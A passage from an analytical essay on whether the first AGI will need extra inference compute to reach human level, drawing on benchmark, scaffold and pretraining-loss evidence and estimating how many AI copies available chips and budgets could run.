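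A plateau is a much weaker objection to the claim that AGI will come first with extra compute. It limits how early that AGI can arrive, but better training shrinks the remaining gap until extra compute can close it. The model then still reaches human level with extra compute before it does at ordinary settings. The two would arrive together only if extra compute added nothing on the last tasks that AI learns to do. The flat results on HealthBench show that this is possible. If the last human skill that AI learns is like HealthBench in this respect, the first AGI will be human-level out of the box.

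Ruiloba Portilla provides some evidence on hard tasks from gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every inference budget. It also tended to gain more from extra tokens on the harder benchmarks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, an extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more per token.

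If strong models gain the most from extra tokens on hard tasks, then running a weak model for a very long time is less likely to produce AGI. But the best model of the day will perform much better with a large budget than at its ordinary settings, which arguably strengthens the case that the first AGI will need extra compute.

### Abilities that only training can supply

Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate for ordinary language tasks leaves out tasks that depend on specific facts or on narrow skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. A system with web access can look up a missing fact, but a missing skill is harder to make up for at run time. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models below a certain size couldn't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks used up their capacity.

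Learning on the job may be the most important ability of this kind. After a year at the hospital, an analyst knows which department exaggerates its needs and which supplier delivers late. A model with fixed parameters learns none of this unless someone trains it again. If the work depends on that sort of experience, the model can't make up for the lack of it by thinking longer about a single report.

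The obvious workaround is to have the system keep notes and read them before each task, which adds inference computation every time. A system that reads 500,000 tokens of notes before writing a 50,000-token report processes eleven times as many tokens as one that already remembers what the notes contain, although reading a token usually costs less than writing one. If notes work well enough, they therefore make it more likely that the first AGI will be expensive to run. If they don't, developers will need a new way for models to learn as they work. A change in training could provide this and supply the last ability needed for AGI without adding any computation per task.

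### A jump in training

The main argument also fails if a single advance carries a model from well below human level to well above it. The size of the advance needed depends on the exchange rate between inference and training compute. Suppose that 100 times the inference is worth 10 to 100 times the training. If a model isn't an AGI even with 100 times the inference, then at ordinary settings it must fall short by more than the equivalent of 10 to 100 times the training. A single advance must be worth more than that to make it an AGI at ordinary settings.

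Advances of nearly that size do happen. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that some improvements made after the main training run raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for less than 1% of the training cost. An improvement at the top of that range could let developers skip the expensive stage, but only if inference is a poor substitute for training.

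Davidson estimated about a 6% chance of a substantial jump around human level, which he defined as more than ten years of progress at the previous pace happening all at once. In the illustration with fivefold growth, a jump worth only about 1.4 to 2.9 years of progress would be enough to skip the expensive stage. The chance of a jump that small is presumably well above 6%, although the jump would also have to come at the right moment.

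Long gaps between training runs could have a similar effect. In the illustration, the hundredfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have been just about enough, even at the best exchange rate for inference. However, a company has partly trained models and smaller test models before it has a finished one. Its staff could run one of these at great expense and have an AGI months before customers saw anything. The public would then wrongly conclude that the first AGI worked out of the box.

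The reviewer of Davidson's report thought that some new trick might rapidly lead to AGI within a few years. The reviewer's examples were a new form of chain of thought, a prompting strategy, a chain of several language models and an advance in architecture. Most of these are ways of running a model rather than training it, and they would probably increase the computation per task. An AGI that arrived suddenly could therefore still be expensive to run.

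### When the extra computation comes in the box

Built-in reasoning blurs the distinction between being human-level out of the box and needing extra inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla reports that, on some mathematics and science benchmarks, reasoning models perform like non-reasoning models trained with ten times as much compute. Developers have already made reasoning the default, and they could do the same with teams of agents and long searches. A future model might work on a report for six hours by default, and it would then count as human-level out of the box.

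The label wouldn't change the model's capabilities per token, though, and those matter more for questions about numbers and cost.

Companies' incentives are another reason to expect the default to lag behind. Villalobos and Atkinson pointed out that inference is the main cost of a model with many users, so companies have an incentive to limit inference compute in what they offer the public. They predicted that companies would have much more capable versions that used more inference compute but wouldn't be available at scale. As long as that incentive holds, a model should reach human level at its most expensive setting before it does at the default.

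### Scarce hardware or missing ideas

The argument so far depends on AGI growing out of language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects AGI to be a different kind of AI, and thinks 10^14 operations a second is a good guess for the computation in a human brain. According to Davidson's report, a chip that does about that many rents for $1 an hour. If Byrnes is right on both points, and the new kind of AI is anywhere near as efficient as a brain, the first AGI could be cheap to run and need no extra computation.

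Other kinds of AI can also benefit from extra inference compute, as the Hex agents did, and the first version of a new algorithm might well be inefficient. But if AGI requires an idea no one has had yet, the main argument for expecting the first AGI to need extra compute is weaker, because computers keep improving while people look for the idea.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined this possibility in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They started from an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The argument assumes, roughly, that cheap computers will have more processing power than a human brain within several decades, and that programmers will probably develop human-level AI within two decades after that. Critics mostly attacked the second assumption, because people could have fast computers without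 knowing how to program a mind.

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, described what follows from each side of that dispute. If hardware is the limit, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford to run it. The first one will need close to the largest computer they can get, leaving little capacity for more copies, and later progress can go only about as fast as hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware will have passed the necessary level years before somebody has the final insight. The developer can then use this "hardware overhang" to immediately run many copies, or faster or bigger ones. Salamon (2011) likewise argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run the first AIs much faster than human speed.

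Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the effects of human-level AI would appear fairly gradually if it came early and abruptly if it came late. They found it hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth transition.

Sandberg saw some evidence for the software side, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical improvement in AI. He suspected that key ideas come one after another and that extra researchers don't speed this up much, so 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

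Language models fit neither case neatly, because a model takes far more computation to train than to run. Hardware can be the limit, with a developer needing every chip it owns for training, and those chips can still run millions of copies afterwards. Heavy use of inference compute reduces that number. If a developer reaches human level only by pushing both training and inference as far as it can, it will have few copies to start with, as in Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case.

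Developments since 2010 have mostly favoured the hardware side. As Ord describes, models gained new abilities fairly predictably as developers added computation and data. That makes a scarce and expensive first AGI more likely than it looked when Sandberg wrote. A plentiful one is most likely if some essential ability, perhaps learning on the job, still depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

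## What current systems show

Today's best models do far better when they reason at length than when they answer at once, as we would expect if the first AGI is going to need a lot of computation per task. It is harder to tell whether they need more computation than their ordinary settings provide, because few published tests run a model the way a customer would.

### Immediate answers

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, measures what models can do without a written chain of thought. It extends earlier research by co-author Ryan Greenblatt and covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use. Prompts and restrictions on answer format stopped the models from writing out any reasoning before they answered.

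GPT-5.5's time horizon under these conditions was about three minutes, measured against people with pencil, paper and a calculator. The horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (uncertainty range 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues compare this with a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks done with written reasoning. They say the two trends diverge after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

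Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for some benchmarks, so they are partly guesses. A second measure avoids this problem by counting the tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needs for the same question, using its shortest successful attempt out of eight. GPT-5.5 could immediately answer about half the questions on which o3-mini needed 1,500 tokens of reasoning. That is a large gain in capabilities per token, but the horizon doubles even more slowly on this measure, every 437 days.

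GPT-6 Astra then broke the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses the same tasks and puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra answers nearly every question correctly, so few are hard enough to measure its limit. AISI's estimate, from mathematics alone, is 30 minutes. Ward and colleagues had projected 7 minutes for 2028 and 25 for 2030. The horizon went from 3 minutes to 30 in less than a year, which would have taken about 3.4 years at the old pace.

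Astra's jump may be less impressive than it looks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differed very little in difficulty for AI, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Astra's jump covers almost exactly that easier range. However, immediate answers to questions may not follow the same pattern as software tasks.

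Astra may also do more computation per token. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, in which each token can pass through the same layers several times. If so, even an immediate answer from Astra uses extra inference compute that a token count misses, and the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter underestimates the total. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that some architecture changes and better pre-training improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

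With written reasoning and tools, models get much further. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 results, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That pace fits METR's November 2025 estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, since a tenfold rise in a year means doubling every 3.6 months. The match is partly luck, because the tasks have changed and the older estimate could have been anything from 75 to 350 minutes.

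The horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

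Even so, reasoning and tools seem to lengthen the tasks a model can do by a factor of at least ten, and more likely about fifty. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it is still strong evidence that the first AGI won't be human-level in its immediate answers. Immediate answers would need four more doublings to get from a 30-minute horizon to an eight-hour working day. At the old pace that would take about four years, and the model would still fail half the time on tasks that long.

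This is much weaker evidence about a model at ordinary settings, because those settings include reasoning. If anything, Astra's result slightly favours the out-of-the-box case, because a model that can do work that would take a human thirty minutes before writing a word has less left to do in its written reasoning.

### The same model under different scaffolds

METR's comparison of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex shows that the software around a model can make little difference. ReAct, the simplest scaffold in the test, is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. Before each step, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several copies propose actions and several more rate them, then carries out only the highest-rated action. Codex is a loop like ReAct with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start subagents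 to search through code or plan the next steps. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds and tell the model to keep to-do lists.

METR tested the difference by drawing random samples from its results over and over and recalculating the horizons each time.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Company's product | Token limit | Samples in which the product came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
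| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

The choice of scaffold made no clear difference to Opus 4.5's performance. GPT-5 probably did a little worse in Codex, although the difference is not statistically significant.

Raising the token limit barely changed Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code. METR reran the test with 32 million tokens because the score was still rising as it approached the original limit, which suggested that the products might have needed more tokens than METR had allowed.

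The transcripts suggest other reasons. Companies build these products for people who check in on the work, but the tests ran without people. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished with a report offering to make further changes, though there was no user to reply. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. In several others, it used most of its limited queries in a script that did not print the results. METR's versions of the products were also somewhat rough, and better prompting might have moderately improved their performance.

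Preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5, the newer model, does better with ReAct, a bare loop, while GPT-5 does better with Triframe. GPT-5 therefore seems to gain from having several copies of itself propose and rate each action. Two models from different companies can't establish that newer models generally need less scaffolding, though such a trend would support the out-of-the-box case.

The scaffolds' different functions may explain why these results seem inconsistent with ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's adapter made such a large difference to GPT-6 Astra. The adapter preserved Astra's earlier reasoning, while Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 subagents and to-do lists, which it could apparently manage without. A scaffold can help enormously by keeping a model's earlier work available, but may add nothing by organising the work for it.

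Models are also taking over the job of organising subagents. Willison (2026) quotes a pre-release review of GPT-6.2 Astra by the developer Theo Browne, who found that on long tasks it could call in many subagents and manage them pretty well. But two hours into building a video game level, the model stopped to ask him which of two obscurely named video files one of its reviewers was writing to. One man's experience is thin evidence, but it suggests that the distinction between model and scaffold becomes less clear when the model can set up the team itself.

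The evidence on scaffolds moderately favours the out-of-the-box case, but it doesn't show that models can do without extra inference compute. METR's limit of 8 million tokens is 160 times what the hospital analyst uses in a day. Models may use less than the limit, but a limit that high is not an ordinary setting.

### How much recent progress came from training

The first AGI looks likely to be expensive to run if models have improved mainly by reasoning for longer, and less likely to be if they have improved mainly through better training. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) argues that the improvement has come mainly from longer reasoning.

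Ord's method divides the gain from a reasoning model into two parts. The first is the improvement over the base model when both use the same amount of computation, which he credits to reinforcement learning. The second is the further improvement when the reasoning model thinks for longer. On the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the first part was 6 percentage points and the second was 28, with chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning therefore accounted for 82% of the gain. He put its share at 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a third benchmark.

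The division is partly a matter of convention. Training also contributed to the second part, because the base model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. But Ord's division suits the question about AGI, because someone has to pay for the extra tokens again on every task.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to a different step in Ord's reasoning. Suppose a model uses 2 million tokens for the hospital's one-day report and 10 million for an audit that would take the analyst a week. The audit costs more because it is a bigger job, and the analyst would also charge more for it. Redwood Research counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. By that standard, time horizons could keep growing without AI becoming any less competitive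 with people. This is a good objection to treating higher bills for longer tasks as a sign of inference scaling, but it doesn't affect Ord's figures for MATH, where the questions stayed the same and the reasoning got longer.

OpenAI has since published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. The losses are in log-perplexity, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The last column of the table converts each loss into a typical value of p, assuming natural logarithms. The losses are as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

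| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Written reasoning doesn't lower this loss, so the record gives a view of training with inference taken out.

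Pretraining loss abruptly began to fall faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

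For the years before 2026, the evidence supports Ord. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, the gap equals more than a year of frontier progress.

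Anthropic seems to have had a similar experience. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll, Kaplan also writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

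Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived and has stayed faster, rather than jumping once and returning to its earlier pace. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The blogger nostalgebraist argues that this reflects a speedup at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's pace doubled separately in late 2025, when large-scale reasoning training reached its models.

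The 2026 figures suggest the opposite, but there are three arguments for discounting them. The first is that the measurement is faulty. OpenAI used a small set of text from its own code, and Ord worries that newer models look better on it because their training includes more code. Ivanov checked this on open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* and found that losses on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together, so the choice of code probably doesn't matter much.

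In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) raises a more persuasive objection, that OpenAI was catching up. gw thinks the company failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then put two years of research into its models at once in about March 2026. Anthropic's curve fits this explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had not stalled beforehand. A company can only catch up once, so the new pace may not last.

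Third, a lower loss can come from a larger model, which uses more computation per token. A fall in loss therefore does not show whether the work now takes less computation.

If training suddenly improved so much, capability scores should have risen faster too, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a change in trend at that point. In a research note from 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as well as in how well they predict text. Progress in using tokens could have raised scores while loss stayed flat, and better pre-training could have driven some of the later gains. This is only a hypothesis, but it matters for the first AGI because two models could reach the same score in different ways, and the one with the better base model would need fewer tokens.

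Ivanov comes closest to an overall split between progress from better prediction and progress from other sources. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year when the base model's loss was held constant. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total. So about half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction, including reinforcement learning as well as longer reasoning. Ord's shares are higher, probably because he measured the step from ordinary models to reasoning models, while Ivanov measured only later progress. It is unknown whether the same split holds for the leading companies' private models.

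The record up to 2025 is fairly strong evidence that the first AGI would need extra inference compute to perform at human level. The 2026 data weaken that conclusion but do not reverse it, because they come mostly from one company and cover less than a year.

### Agent teams and ordinary work

The largest projects AI has completed so far were team efforts. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, so the agents covered about 625 pages a day, which for a team of fifty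 would be about a dozen pages per agent. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

These projects are weaker evidence for the laborious kind of AGI than they first appear. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, and the agents had to write out the arguments in enough detail for a computer to check them. Such work is nearly ideal for a team of agents because it divides into thousands of separate statements that a proof checker can verify.

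The projects show that AI can use a great deal of computation to produce a great deal of checked mathematics, but the size of the teams doesn't show that a single agent falls short on the individual pieces. Mathematicians would also need a large team for the classification, so by Redwood Research's definition the number of agents counts as extra inference only if the work cost more relative to human labour.

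Single models have produced some equally striking results. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to find the source of the unexplained numbers in a US cryptography standard, after human searchers had failed. That is a short search, but "a single model" can still mean many copies running in parallel, so comparing teams with single models gives only weak evidence for either case.

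Current systems look less capable on ordinary professional work. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The best result was on a data centre analysis, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

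Models did much worse on Epoch's work than on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, where they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. The main difference is probably that programs can score METR's tasks. Epoch's work includes deciding which findings are important, and the models struggled with that. They also reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

More computation could help with the last of these faults, because a scaffold can make a model write ten drafts. But the best draft still has to be chosen, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that bias is a poor judge of its own drafts, so extra compute would produce more text but not reliably a better report. If better judgement has to come from training, a model that has it may not need the extra drafts. For this kind of work, Epoch's results give some support to the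 view that the first AGI would be human-level out of the box, though no such system exists yet.

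## How many copies could run at first

If the first AGI needs no more tokens than the hospital analyst, its developer may be able to run tens of millions of copies, or tens of thousands on the same chips if it needs a thousand times as many tokens. The starting number matters most if progress then stalls. For instance, a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips just as AGI arrives, and the world would be limited to the copies its existing chips could run.

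### From chips to human equivalents

Estimates usually start with the chips that trained the model, because the developer can reuse them to run it. GPT-4, for example, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. If the run lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips performed about 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second.

GPT-4 reportedly has 1.76 trillion parameters and perhaps uses a tenth of them for each token. At two operations per parameter used, a token takes about 3.5 × 10^11 operations, so the chips could produce about 6.9 million tokens a second. People read about 238 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens a second. If people also think at that speed, the chips could produce tokens as fast as about 1.3 million people think.

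This would be the number of human equivalents only if each of GPT-4's tokens did as much as a human token. If each did a thousandth as much, the chips would do the work of only 1,300 people. The whole estimate is therefore

human equivalents = available operations per second ÷ (operations per token × human tokens per second) × capabilities per token.

The 2024 essay that framed the question in terms of "out of the box" uses the same quantities, but its printed formula puts capabilities per token in the denominator. This must be a mistake, because a weaker model would then yield more human equivalents. The essay's tables apply the term correctly, so the mistake doesn't affect its results.

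Human speed in tokens is hard to estimate. People type at about 1.2 tokens a second, while Davidson allowed 10 words (13.3 tokens) a second as a deliberately generous total for writing, thinking and speaking. The hospital analyst's 50,000 tokens in an eight-hour day come to 1.7 a second. The choice of speed changes the number of copies by a factor of up to 11 if we assume that capabilities per token are 1.

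The estimate of how many tokens a human analyst uses in a day doesn't affect the number of copies once someone has measured how many tokens the AI needs to do a day's human work. If the analyst uses 100,000 tokens a day instead of 50,000, the AI's capabilities per token are twice as high as we thought, and the two corrections cancel out.

### A chip-based estimate for 2030

The essay's most concrete estimate starts from the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, which could produce about 256 tokens a second when running GPT-4. Projections by Epoch AI suggested that a leading company might have the equivalent of 102 million H100s in 2030, and might train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. If the developer splits that increase evenly between a bigger model and more data, the model has 100 times as many parameters as GPT-4. Each chip then produces 2.56 tokens a second, and all of them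 together produce 261 million.

Dividing by human reading speed gives 49.5 million human equivalents. The last column below assumes that future chips spend less time waiting for data from memory, which might raise the count by a factor of about 3.3, according to the essay.

| Capabilities per token | Human equivalents in 2030 | With better use of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 million | 165 million |
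| 0.1 | 4.95 million | 16.5 million |
| 0.01 | 495,000 | 1.65 million |
| 0.001 | 49,500 | 165,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4,950 | 16,500 |

The number of chips no longer seems unrealistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, after roughly fourfold growth in each of the previous two years. At that pace, the company would pass 102 million around the end of 2028, although it may well run into limits on world chip production first.

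The hundredfold increase in model size is more doubtful. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters per token, which is not clearly more than GPT-4 used. If models stay small, the counts in the table are too low.

### What the high estimates assume

Between 2022 and 2024, several people estimated how many copies of an AGI could run at first, and most gave very large numbers. The forecasters included Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team before publishing his forecasts.

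| Who | Estimate | Assumption about running a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Several hundred million copies for about a year each | Apparently, a copy needs about as much computation as a human brain |
| Davidson | 300,000 copies of GPT-4, 3 million of GPT-5, 30 million of GPT-6 | Computation per token rises tenfold with each generation |
| Aschenbrenner | Perhaps 100 million human equivalents, soon running at ten or more times human speed | The cost per token stays about the same |
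| Amodei | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Bigger models and faster chips cancel out, so speed stays about the same |

Davidson's estimates of the number of copies rise because he assumed each new generation has ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training then takes 100 times as much computation, but each token takes only ten times as much. A developer with enough chips for the bigger training run can therefore run ten times as many copies afterwards, so the number of copies grows with the square root of training compute. Aschenbrenner thought better algorithms would cancel the tenfold rise in computation per token, in which case the number of copies would grow as fast as training compute.

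These assumptions concern how much compute a token, or a second of brain-like computation, requires. None of the four estimates is adjusted for an AGI that needs more tokens than a person to do the same work, so they apply to the out-of-the-box case. Needing extra tokens would reduce them in direct proportion. If capabilities per token were 0.01, meaning the AGI needed 100 times as many tokens as a person, Aschenbrenner's estimate would fall from 100 million to 1 million.

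Davidson foresaw the expensive case in his footnote, but his 30 million does not include it.

### Fewer, smarter AIs

*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* reaches a much lower estimate by comparing a computing budget with the hourly cost of running each copy. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If spending tripled every year for three years, it would reach about $15 million an hour. Greenblatt supposed that a top human expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI to match one costs ten times as much, or $3,000 an hour. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about 5,000 copies running at once.

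At $3,000 an hour each, $15 million an hour pays for 5,000 AIs running at once. Because AIs can work around the clock, Greenblatt counted four AI hours for every hour a person works, so the 5,000 AIs do the work of 20,000 people.

The spending forecast has been close so far. Tripling each year from $5 billion gives $15 billion for 2025 and $45 billion for 2026. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. If an AGI with Greenblatt's cost ratio had arrived in 2026, $50 billion a year would have paid for about 7,600 human equivalents.

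The cost ratio of 10 is a supposition, though, and the result depends entirely on it:

| Cost ratio | Human equivalents for $15 million an hour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 200,000 |
| 0.1 | 2 million |
| 0.01 | 20 million |

This budget would yield 100 million expert equivalents only if the cost ratio were 0.002, which means $0.60 an hour for work that earns a person $300. Costs may eventually fall that far, but that is a strong assumption about the first system that can do the work. Greenblatt also left out any rise in the price of computation caused by demand for AI, and such a rise would reduce every count in the table.

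The "fewer" AIs in Greenblatt's title are these 20,000, and the "smarter" ones come once costs fall. At a cost ratio of 0.01, the developer could run 20 million expert-level AIs, or use some of the same chips to push a few AIs well above that level, if extra computation still improves performance there.

A company might run fewer than 20,000 copies, since cheaper AI may be a better use of its chips. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined that expert-level AI costs ten times as much as a human, and AI with ordinary human skill a hundredth as much. The budget for 20,000 copies of the expert AI would then pay for 20 million copies of the ordinary AI. The company should choose the expert AI only for problems that no number of ordinary copies could solve, such as finding the flaw in a new chip design.

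Speed also complicates the choice. A developer can often finish a job sooner by running it on more chips at once, but this usually costs more. If a rival is about to release the same product, a few fast AIs may be worth more than many slow ones.

No single count exactly fits a system with uneven abilities. Greenblatt argues that a count still works as a lower bound if the AI is at least as good as top experts at everything, because the AI can then replace a person in any role. Earlier systems have no such bound because they fail outright at some tasks. For example, a million copies of a model that can't judge which findings are important could not replace one good research director.

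### Counting the digital workers of today

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the tasks that AI could already do. Its median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

OpenAI had roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models, enough to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5. Estimating from usage led to a similar figure. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch guessed that they averaged 4,000 tokens each and that other software using OpenAI's models added a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two methods and settled on about 19 trillion.

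It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. Humans think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If GPT-5's tokens were as good as human ones, 19 trillion would be a day's output from 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work takes 0.8 million to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would equal the output of only 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

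These figures give a rare estimate of capabilities per token. GPT-5 used 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do work that took a person 240,000, so each of its tokens did 0.03 to 0.3 times as much work as a human token. But these were software tasks that GPT-5 could do. Its capabilities per token were presumably lower on harder work, and were effectively zero on work it couldn't do with any number of tokens.

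If an AGI needed as much computation as the human brain, the same chips could run only about 100,000 workers. The standard estimate for the brain is 10^15 operations a second, while GPT-5 would use between 200 and 1,200 times less to produce tokens at the speed of human thought. Nobody knows whether an AGI's computation would be closer to GPT-5's or to the brain's, which is a large part of why estimates for the same hardware differ so much.

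The capacity to run agents has grown quickly since then. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that it grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew only 2.6 times. If OpenAI had kept its share of the world's capacity and gone on running the same model, its 7 million digital workers would have become about 32 million within a year. In practice, OpenAI has been increasing its share but has also moved to newer models, which may cost more or less to run.

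Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that all the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. They assume that the number of chips is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Working nonstop, the agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as the upper bound.

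These figures count sessions and hours, not human equivalents, so they include hours in which an agent makes no progress. Suppose each session produces 35 tokens a second, about four times the speed of human thought, and capabilities per token are 0.01 times a human's. An hour of the agent's time is then worth about two and a half minutes of a person's, and the estimate of 140 to 700 million full-time employees falls to between 6 and 29 million. The estimate also covers all the world's new chips, while the first AGI would probably belong to one company.

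Long tasks reduce the number of copies further. To write each new token, the chips must fetch stored results from memory for everything already in the model's context window. A longer context therefore slows the chips and leaves room for fewer simultaneous jobs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled this for Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The last two columns of the table convert the results into human equivalents at reading speed.

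| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Human equivalents at capabilities per token of 1 | At 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 3.8 billion | 38 million |
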